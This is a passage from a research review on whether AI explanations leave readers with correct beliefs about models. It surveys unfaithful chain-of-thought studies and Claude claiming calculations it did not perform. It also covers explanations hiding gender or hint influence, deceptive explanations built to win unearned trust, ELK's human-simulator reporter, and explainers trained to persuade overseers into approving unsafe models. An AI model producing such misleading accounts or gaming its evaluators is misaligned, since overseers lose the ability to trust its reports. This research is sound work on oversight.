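Someone can predict a model's answers well and still misunderstand how it reaches them, as with the two sorting programs. The student who read about school lunches needed to know only that GPT-4 accepted a certain fact and would probably apply it again, not whether that fact had produced the original answer. Similarly, someone who wrongly chose B in the sprint question would still expect the model to multiply 60 metres by the number of sprints if that number changed. The same readers could succeed at one task and fail at the other, but the two studies don't show this because they used different people and models.

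Explanations passed marginally at best on beliefs about behaviour in Hong and Roth's study, and failed almost completely on beliefs about process in Levy and colleagues' study, at least for the readers and problems tested in the latter. This failure doesn't show that the reasoning text was false or had no effect on the model. The deletion experiments found sentences that affected the model, but readers couldn't identify them.

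How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who needs only the model's next answer doesn't need to understand the role of "let me break this down". But an overseer who finds a suspicious sentence in a chain of thought may need to know whether it influenced what the model did, and these results suggest that just reading the text is a poor way to find out.

### Confidence and trust

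Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied what makes people trust a model after seeing an explanation. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors images with highlighted regions, supposedly the parts that a model had relied on. Each image came with a score for how accurately the highlighting reflected the model. The researchers made up the highlights and the scores, so they could pair a medically sensible highlight with a very low score, or the reverse.

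For chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended mainly on whether the highlight covered the relevant part of the lung. Such a highlight raised their trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, by 1.8 points when the score was high and by 1.1 when it was low. One doctor called the highlighting "more important than any F value stats" (the score). In effect, the doctors judged the explanation by its plausibility, even when they had been warned that it misrepresented the model.

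Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on the score, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The students were the laypeople for X-rays, and the score had no statistically significant effect on them in that task. For doctors judging the sex of butterflies, which they had not been taught to do, the effect was significant in only one of two comparisons.

More recent studies ask people whether a model's answer is correct. This belief differs from those in a simulation test, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which readers usually have to infer but the researchers could calculate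 from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished the two only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The explanations conveyed little of the usable information the models had about their own reliability.

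Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. People scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to mean much. Those phrases did affect people's confidence in the expected direction. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. A short, accurate statement of uncertainty may therefore do more than a long justification to help people judge how likely an answer is to be right.

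A newer experiment used problems that participants were unlikely to solve themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and received 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each condition had 25 people.

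| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the full reasoning and the post-hoc argument made people accept answers regardless of whether they were right. Their figures support this for the post-hoc argument but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They recommend giving arguments on both sides, the only condition in the table that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements,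 so differences of a few points are unreliable.

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the post-hoc arguments and only 56.5% of the reasoning texts, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc arguments and had no part in producing the answers. Many readers evidently came away with a false belief about where the answer came from. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

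Explanations can also change how much people check for themselves. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let people inspect the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. People inspected the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but they still checked it if the explanation seemed inadequate.

### Can model readers stand in for people?

Models cost so little to run that researchers can collect thousands of predictions from them, and all five readers in Mayne and colleagues' main test were models. If people respond to explanations differently from models, we can't infer from such results what people will learn from the explanations.

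Hong and Roth compared their students' predictions with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model reader. The students and the model agreed on 60.1% of questions without explanations and 59.1% with them. For GPT-4.1, the stronger reader, their figures average about 57% in both cases. With only two possible answers, random guessing would produce agreement half the time.

Even 60% agreement may reflect little more than both readers often being right. Across the full set of questions about GPT-4, the weaker model reader was right about 84% of the time when it made a prediction without an explanation. The students were right 61% of the time. If the model was as accurate on the students' questions, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the two would still agree on about 58% of them, and the model would be a poor guide to which questions people get wrong.

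A model reader could still be useful if explanations that helped it also tended to help people, but the evidence for this is also discouraging. The students gained 2 points, much less than either model reader, partly because the models could decline to guess and the students couldn't.

The students gained most on follow-ups that added background facts, whereas both model readers gained least on those questions when reading GPT-4's explanations. This difference is only suggestive, because the students' gains were too small to rank the question types with any confidence. On follow-ups that supposed that a condition had changed, the weaker model and the students gave opposite predictions 65% of the time without explanations and 70% with them.

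If an explanation helps a model reader, that is good evidence that it contains useful information, but much weaker evidence that a person will find that information. Researchers who want to make claims about people could use models to screen many explanations and then test the most promising ones on human readers.

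## How do plausible explanations mislead, and can inaccurate ones inform?

An explanation can match the model's computation and still leave its reader with false beliefs, or fail to match it and leave the reader with correct ones. The computation standard and the belief standard give different results only in these two cases.

| | Reader's beliefs are correct | Reader's beliefs are false |
|---|---|---|
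| **Matches the computation** | Claude's working for the square root of 0.64 | An accurate highlight in a film review |
| **Doesn't match** | Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 | Claude's working for a difficult cosine |

The three Claude cases come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarises experiments on how the model's internal activity produces its answers. In one case, a problem that requires the square root of 0.64, Claude's explanation meets both standards. Claude writes out its steps, and the researchers found internal activity for one of them, the square root of 64. A reader could reasonably expect Claude to treat the square root of 0.49 in the same way.

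When the problem instead requires the cosine of a large number that Claude can't easily calculate, Claude sometimes claims to have calculated it and gives an answer, but the researchers found no trace of any calculation. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. The explanation fails by both standards. It appears to be inaccurate, and a reader who trusts it will expect Claude's other cosines to be right too, although they may be little better than guesses.

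In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example, the system highlighted "disappointed", although "Iran" had in effect determined the answer. The highlight would meet a narrow version of the computation standard, because the system's second component did answer from that word. It fails the belief standard because it misleads readers about what mattered, and that seems the better verdict for anyone who intends to rely on the highlight. As an extreme case of accuracy without understanding, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful by definition, but people can't easily interpret them.

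Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers is false, but it leads readers to make correct predictions about many sums. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on which other sums they will need to make predictions about.

### Explanations that leave out a reason

Much of the research on plausible but misleading explanations builds on a 2023 test by Miles Turpin and colleagues. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses this test. Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people from a social bias benchmark. They supplemented each question with weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible choice.

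In one such question from Mayne and colleagues, a truck driver and a professor are raising money for a community centre. The truck driver asks for advice on raising funds, the professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model has to choose who is incompetent. Suppose it picks the truck driver and gives his need for advice as the reason. The two people then swap behaviour, and the model still picks the truck driver, now citing the paperwork. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that his occupation determined the choice. Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations could hide social bias on this task.

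Matton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about two candidates for a nursing job. One is 54, highly intelligent and compassionate. The other is 26, enjoys helping people and is excellent at solving problems. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

| | Older candidate is a man, younger a woman | Older candidate is a woman, younger a man |
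|---|---|---|
| Chose the 54-year-old | 26% | 70% |
| Chose the 26-year-old | 74% | 30% |
| Explanation referred to traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanation referred to age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanation referred to gender | 0% | 0% |

In one explanation, the 26-year-old candidate was better qualified because only she had problem-solving skills. After the swap, the model chose the older candidate, with the explanation that her age and experience might give her an advantage. Someone who read the first explanation would expect the 26-year-old to remain the favourite, and would be wrong about 70% of the answers to the second question. These explanations fail both standards, since gender clearly affected the answers and no explanation mentioned it.

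To look for such patterns across many questions, Matton and colleagues measure how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when they change a concept in the question, such as the candidates' genders. They also measure how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two measures across concepts. A concept like gender, which has a large effect but is never mentioned in the explanations, lowers the score.

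This method uses a second model to edit the questions and interpret the explanations, so it needs no reader. On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5's explanations were more faithful than those of the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models' explanations hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

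In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) still found that when a planted hint changed a model's answer, the model's explanation usually left out the hint. One such hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer C.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* when all five of their model readers make the wrong prediction after reading it. Explanations improved the readers' predictions on average, but every model the paper reports on produced some highly misleading ones. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. It was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

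Each of these readers was wrong about 16% to 23% of the time with the explanations. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have been wrong together in only about 3 cases out of 10,000. Something the readers had in common must have misled them.

An explanation can count as highly misleading without having caused the readers' errors. The definition doesn't require that any reader would have been right without the explanation, so it includes cases in which the model's answer was too surprising for anyone to predict. The models' inconsistency also adds to the count. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's usual answer to every question would be wrong about 6% of the time, and 7.4% of that model's explanations were highly misleading. A stricter measure would count only explanations that turned correct predictions into wrong ones. The published rates are therefore better read as upper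 limits on how often explanations misled all five readers.

In the clearest example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside (two doctors, an executive and one other). If it swerves, it will kill four women crossing on a red signal (two doctors, an executive and one other).

GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. Its explanation was that both options killed four people, but swerving would deliberately redirect the car into pedestrians who weren't in its path. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a "principle of not taking active measures" that cause direct harm.

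Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. Swerving was still the active choice and would kill four pedestrians, so a reader who took the principle seriously would expect the models to choose the barrier again, but both chose to swerve.

In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men. A preference for sparing women would explain both answers, but a principle of inaction explains only the first. However, each model answered each version only once, so a nearly undecided model might have switched by chance. Repeating both questions many times, as Matton and colleagues did with the nurses, would show how much gender mattered. Still, two models from different companies switched in the same direction, which hints that gender played a role.

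The belief standard gives a clearer result here. We can't tell from the two answers whether the principle played some part in the first, perhaps alongside gender. But the explanation gave readers a false expectation about the second answer, whatever happened inside the model.

### Which features raise the risk?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations mislead mainly by hiding prejudice, as cases like the nurses and the car might suggest. They divided the rate of highly misleading explanations when a given feature differed between the two questions by the rate when it didn't, and called the result the *relative risk*. If 8% of explanations were highly misleading when two people's education differed and 5% when it was the same, the relative risk for education would be 1.6.

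For income predictions, the paper's detailed results give a relative risk of 1.60 for education and 1.29 for occupation, while its main text gives lower figures of about 1.4 and 1.25. The relative risk was about 1.0 for race, sex and age. For breast cancer, radiation therapy had the highest relative risk, at 1.83. In the moral dilemmas, the relative risk was only about 1.1 when the scenarios contrasted people of different social value, such as doctors and criminals.

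Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how relevant features affect an answer, not an attempt to hide social bias. The averages fit this conclusion, but a relative risk of 1.0 for race doesn't show that explanations mention race when it affects the answer. If race rarely changes a model's answer, explanations could omit it in every case where it does and still spoil too few predictions to noticeably change the average. Sonnet's explanation of the executive's income, which left out race and marital status, could be one of those cases.

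Education may also have a high relative risk partly because changing it often changes the answer, which makes the new answer harder to predict. Mayne and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a feature's importance and its relative risk across all the datasets, but it was strong in the income dataset, so this could explain some of the result there. It can't explain the pattern in the breast cancer dataset, where the degree of malignancy affected the answers most but didn't raise the risk.

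A model's stated confidence gives readers some indication of how much they can learn about the model from its explanation. When models labelled their confidence as high, their explanations raised readers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 points when they labelled it as low. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium, although small open-weight models showed no consistent trend. The label didn't indicate whether the answer itself was right, since models were correct 57% of the time at high confidence and 68% at low. High stated confidence may therefore be a reason to trust what an explanation suggests about the model, but not to trust its conclusions about the patient's health.

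### Does a convincing explanation predict better?

When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are correct. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

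Chen and colleagues tested whether plausibility is generally a poor guide. They collected four explanations for each question from two models, which each explained before answering in one run and after answering in another. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the researchers compared these ratings with precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the explanation led to the right prediction. Among explanations of the same question, the average correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

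Noisy plausibility ratings can't fully explain such a low figure, because different people's ratings correlated at 0.388. The precision scores were probably noisy too, since each came from a small number of follow-up questions. That noise would hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. A reader choosing between two explanations of the same answer therefore learns very little from which one sounds better, though the result doesn't mean that plausible explanations are worse than others.

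Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, show that trying to make an explanation look more human can make it less accurate. In their study, a model first labels a text, for instance by judging a film review positive. It then explains the label by changing the review as little as possible so that its own judgement would become negative. Finally, it labels the edited version without being told what to expect, and the explanation counts as faithful if the label changes. This resembles a belief test with one question, because the edit leads the reader to believe that this change would reverse the model's answer.

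The researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences whose relationship the model had to judge. In one condition, the model identified the main reasons for its label before editing the text to change that label. This extra step made the explanations look better, because the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. But the edits changed the model's label less often, so the explanations were worse by the belief standard.

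Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt instead of what drove the model's decision. A simpler possibility is that the guided edits targeted the right words but changed too few of them. Comparing guided and unguided edits of the same size would help distinguish these possibilities.

In some comparisons, explanations that looked more human were also more faithful. Larger models' edits changed the label more often and overlapped more with the words people had marked. With each doubling of model size, the label changed about 12 percentage points more often. More capable models seem to be better both at finding the relevant evidence and at identifying what would change their own answers. The two qualities did not rise together when the prompt pushed the model to look for human-like reasons.

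### Explanations designed to mislead

In an older experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) designed explanations to win people's trust without deserving it. They wrote a set of rules, some using race and gender, for deciding whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. Because people could read the rules, the researchers could ask experts whether they would trust the system if they knew how it worked.

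They then had an algorithm search for a second set of rules that imitated the first. The second set could not use race or gender, and it favoured features the experts considered relevant, such as earlier time in jail. They presented the second set as an explanation of the first. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when shown this explanation than when shown the system's real rules.

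An explanation can leave out a feature that the system uses and still match its decisions, because features are often correlated. Suppose that everyone of one race in the data lives in the north of a city and everyone else lives in the south. An explanation based on address will then match the decisions of a system that uses race for every defendant. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the rate of agreement *fidelity*, and they prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about whether to trust the system.

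They also prove that misleading explanations exist under less extreme conditions. In simplified form, one exists if

error of the best explanation + 2 × error from avoiding race + extra error from explaining with permitted features only ≤ error the user will tolerate

The first term is how often the best explanation that can use any feature disagrees with the system. The second involves how often the best system that avoids race and gender disagrees with the real one. The third is the additional disagreement from requiring the explanation to avoid those features too. If the three errors are 2%, 3% and 1%, the left side is 9%. A user who accepts up to 10% disagreement could then receive an explanation that seems accurate enough and never mentions race.

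This explanation would pass a careless belief test because it helps readers predict what the system will decide about ordinary defendants. But readers would mispredict the decision for a defendant who differed only in race. Mayne and colleagues take their test cases from real records, and if race and address always go together in those records, no real case will separate them. The tester would have to invent one, even though invented cases can be unrealistic. The computation standard works better here because it depends directly on whether the system used race.

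*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a larger experiment on how deceptive explanations affect what people believe about the world. The 1,192 participants provided 23,840 observations on material such as true and false news headlines. An AI system classified the material honestly or deceptively, with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive classifications alone, and more than honest explanations did.

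This experiment doesn't directly test the belief standard, which concerns what readers believe about the model. Someone could believe a false headline and still predict the AI's next answer correctly. The experiment does show that an explanation's persuasiveness is no evidence that the resulting beliefs are true. Measuring how much readers changed their beliefs would have favoured the deceptive explanations.

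### When a false account predicts well

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When researchers asked how, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers found a different process inside the model. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined these results to get 95.

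Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these helices with what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

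Claude's explanation is largely wrong by the computation standard. But a reader who believes it will predict that Claude gives 75 for 47 + 28, and will very probably be right. An accurate explanation, that Claude combines a rough estimate with a guess at the last digit, might have led the reader to wrongly expect mistakes on many easy sums.

The false explanation deserves only limited credit for this, because anyone who expects Claude to add correctly would have predicted 75 without reading it. Its simulatability gain on such sums would therefore be close to zero. It could help a reader who thought Claude remembered the answers to common sums. That reader would correctly learn that Claude works the sum out and that the last digits matter separately.

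The explanation misleads readers who apply it to longer numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so they will expect Claude to add long numbers reliably. But carrying starts with the last digits, and language models write from left to right. A model that writes its answer directly has to choose the first digits before it has worked through the later ones.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models handle this by looking one digit ahead, and make mistakes when a carry comes from further along. Two sums show why:

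- 142 + 255 = 397
- 147 + 255 = 402

In both sums, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9. A model that looks only one digit ahead can't tell whether to begin the answer with 3 or 4, because that depends on the ones digits. A reader who thought the model used the school method would expect it to get both sums right, and could be wrong.

Carries can also travel much further. In 77778 + 22222, the last digits start a carry that runs through every column and makes the answer 100,000. If the first number were 77777, the answer would be 99,999. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) discusses a small model that was trained to add numbers but failed on rare sums of this kind.

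These mistakes come from other models, so they show where Claude's explanation is most likely to mislead, but they don't show that it does. A model can also avoid the problem by writing out the carries before it answers, and the school method would then be a true account of what it did.

The belief standard seems good enough for someone checking a restaurant bill, because the explanation won't lead them to expect the wrong total. The computation standard gives a more useful warning to someone deciding whether to trust the model with long numbers. A belief test could give the same warning only if it included sums with long chains of carries, and a tester who believed Claude's explanation would have little reason to include them.

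## What happens when an explainer is rewarded for its effect on the reader?

Most of the explanations described so far came from models not trained on readers' responses. A developer who accepts the belief standard may want to train a model by rewarding it whenever its explanation leaves a reader with correct beliefs. But training can reward only what somebody can measure, and nobody can check everything a reader believes about a model.

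### Three rewards

Suppose the developer of the heart disease model wants it to give the doctor better explanations. The reward could depend on any of three things.

| Reward | What the doctor does | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rates the explanation, or decides whether to use the model | Only her response |
| Accuracy on checkable questions | Predicts the model's answer for the younger man | The model's answer, which running it will supply |
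| Accuracy on everything | Forms beliefs about anything the model does or represents, such as whether it took the profile for a test | The truth about all of it |

The belief standard is accuracy across all of the reader's beliefs. It can't serve as a reward, because measuring that accuracy requires answers that nobody has. It is also incomplete, because nearly every explanation improves some beliefs and worsens others, so someone would have to decide how much each belief counts.

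Approval is the easiest reward to collect and the easiest for a model to earn without informing anyone. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback to teach it to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people believed it had grasped the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. An explanation can likewise earn approval by looking like a list of the model's real reasons, even when it isn't one.

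The doctor's accuracy on checkable questions is a much better reward than her good opinion, since the explainer gets no reward for an explanation she likes if she then predicts wrongly. The developer still has to hope that explanations that inform her on these questions will also inform her on questions no one can check.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why that hope might fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

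Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The system could predict that video only if it somehow represented the tampering, so in a sense it knows that the diamond is gone. This knowledge is *latent* because the video doesn't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of how to train the system to report it.

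An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the right answer, and hope that it will answer honestly in harder cases too. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the thief's bag.
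- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposed solutions and compares their answers to the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What the camera shows | What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
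| Diamond on the pedestal | A thief took it and hacked the camera | No | Yes |

People can tell what happened in the training cases, so both reporters always answer correctly and earn the same reward. If people make mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator earns more because it reproduces those mistakes.

The human simulator tells people what they would have concluded anyway, so its simulatability gain is zero and it is useless by the belief standard. But the direct translator's gain is also zero in the training cases, where people already know the answer. The developer could instead use readers who know less than the person checking their beliefs. Both reporters could then tell readers something new, but training might produce a reporter that simulates the checker.

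How serious this problem is depends on how the reader's beliefs are checked. If a belief is about what a model will answer for the next patient, the developer can check it by running the model, so a reporter that predicts the result of the check is predicting the truth. The problem is worse for beliefs about the model's internal state, which someone has to judge, and for beliefs about behaviour that is too rare, slow or dangerous to produce on demand.

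### What the formal version proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show how the facts of a situation, an agent's decision and its reward affect one another. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes that fact before deciding, and every other fact is latent for the agent. Some facts are also latent for the developers, and the training reward can't depend directly on those.

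Within this framework, Friedl and colleagues define three properties that people often run together:

- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the true value of whatever the question is about.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it has observed.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if it acts in the best way for its reward however circumstances change.

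In one example, a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside and he repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. A solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a training strategy that produces a robustly capable agent whose answers are all honest, including those about facts the developers can't observe.

They first prove that if an agent's observations are enough to settle a question, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who can recognise true answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding them.

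The other results concern an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator believes. (The human simulator is one example.) Suppose an engineer trains an AI to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will reproduce them and so be dishonest. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on trickier code, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

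This last result applies to any training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, and it depends mainly on that condition. An agent that tells the truth and one that matches a perfect evaluator give the same answers throughout training, so such a strategy may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is.

The paper's abstract says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. This claim seems slightly stronger than the theorem, because a developer might judge agents by their behaviour but favour the simplest one that does well. Simplicity may not favour honesty, though. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a system that represents the world atom by atom. Translating its knowledge into "the diamond is on the pedestal" could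 be more complicated than simulating a person watching the video.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which avoids the problem of translation. In their proofs, the evaluator forms an opinion that the agent's answer doesn't change, and the agent earns a reward if its answer matches that opinion. But an explanation is supposed to change what the evaluator thinks, so an explainer can also earn its reward by influencing the opinion it is judged against.

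### Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what economists now call *cheap talk*, in which a sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it. If the sender wants approval whatever the truth is, it will always send the message that gets the most approval, so a sensible receiver learns to ignore the message. Some information can get through when the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree.

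*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. Before learning the truth, the sender publicly commits to a rule for choosing messages. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs correctly, and does what is best for her given those beliefs. The sender can still benefit by choosing a rule that reveals only part of what it learns.

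In this example with invented numbers, 30 of every 100 AI models are safe. A reader approves a model if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. An explainer knows which models are safe and earns a reward for each approval.

Without an explanation, the reader gives every model a 30% chance of being safe and approves none of them. The explainer then adopts a rule of calling all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones "safe". The reader hears "safe" about 60 models, half of which are safe, so she gives each a 50% chance and approves them all. She correctly gives the other 40 a 0% chance.

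| Per 100 models | No explanation | Persuasive explainer | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Safe but rejected | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe but approved | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reader's probability and the truth, counting safe as 1 and unsafe as 0, so lower is better. Without an explanation, her score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. With the persuasive explainer, her squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 on 60% of the models and zero on the rest, so her score falls by 29% to 0.15. Her beliefs are also *calibrated*, since exactly half of the models she gives a 50% chance of being safe are safe.

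Yet she makes as many wrong decisions as before, because the explainer has replaced 30 needless rejections with 30 approvals of unsafe models. The explainer is rewarded for approvals, and she now approves 60 models out of 100 instead of none. A tester who looked only for an improvement in the reader's Brier score would pass this explainer, so a positive gain doesn't rule out manipulation.

The explainer can't get more than 60 approvals. Because the reader updates correctly, her beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The explainer gets the most approvals by raising her belief to 50%, just enough for her to approve, and letting it fall to zero for the other models. If it called any more unsafe models "safe", the chance that a model called "safe" really is safe would drop below 50%, and she would approve nothing.

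A more cautious reader would make the explainer more honest. If she required a 90% chance of safety, the explainer could call only about 1 in 21 unsafe models "safe" before she stopped approving the models it called safe. She would approve about 33 models, of which about 3 would be unsafe.

An explainer rewarded based on the reader's Brier score would do best by disclosing everything, so the example doesn't count against rewarding accuracy. The mistake is to reward approval and then treat an improvement in accuracy as proof that the explainer was trying to inform.

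Few people could convince others that they will follow a rule like this. A trained model comes closer, because testers can measure how often it is right when it says "safe", provided that it behaves the same way when they aren't testing it. A model could also learn the rule from being trained on approval, without anyone designing it.

Cheng and You's experiments show that a model can learn to persuade when it is rewarded for its effect on the reader. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train language models to move another language model towards endorsing a debatable claim. The reward depended on the other model's final stance, regardless of whether the claim was true. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and it could also persuade readers it hadn't trained with. The claims were about topics of public debate, so the experiments don't show how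 well a model could learn to persuade readers about itself.

### Causal stories that fit the data

The persuasive explainer in the example made false claims about 30 models. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who can't falsify data but chooses which variables to reveal and suggests how they cause one another.

In their main example, people with an MBA earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree itself raises earnings. She knows about the correlation but suspects that people who take MBAs would have earned more anyway.

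The school draws her attention to one more variable, work experience, which does raise earnings. In the true data, experience and MBAs are unrelated in the population as a whole but related among people who earn the same. For instance, someone with a high salary and little experience is more likely to be very able, and therefore to have an MBA.

The employee considers how experience, earnings and MBAs could be connected. If experience raised earnings and high earnings led people to take MBAs, experienced people would be more likely to have MBAs, but they aren't. The only causal story about these three variables that fits all the data is that experience and MBAs each raise earnings, so she accepts this story, which is false.

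Burkovskaya and Starkov distinguish a naive receiver, who accepts any story that fits the data, from a sophisticated one, who accepts a story only when the data rule out every alternative. The employee is sophisticated in this sense, but even a sophisticated receiver considers only the variables she has heard of. A reader who suspected that a hidden factor influenced both the degree and the earnings would be harder to persuade.

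Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that no choice of variables can convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal link runs opposite to its true direction. But when suitable variables exist, the sender can often create belief in a link with just one or two. Removing that belief is harder. If the employee's boss tells her about ability, she still sees a relationship between MBAs and earnings among equally able people, because social skills also contribute. He has to reveal every common cause before the relationship disappears.

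Explanations of AI models could mislead in the same way. Suppose a lending model bases its decisions on race and debt, and race is correlated with address but not with debt. An explainer mentions only address and debt. An auditor who studies past decisions will find the same pattern the employee did and conclude that address affects the decisions.

But the auditor, unlike the employee, can test the explanation by running the model. If she changes only an applicant's address, the decision stays the same, which contradicts the explanation.

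### Would it be enough for the explainer to say only true things?

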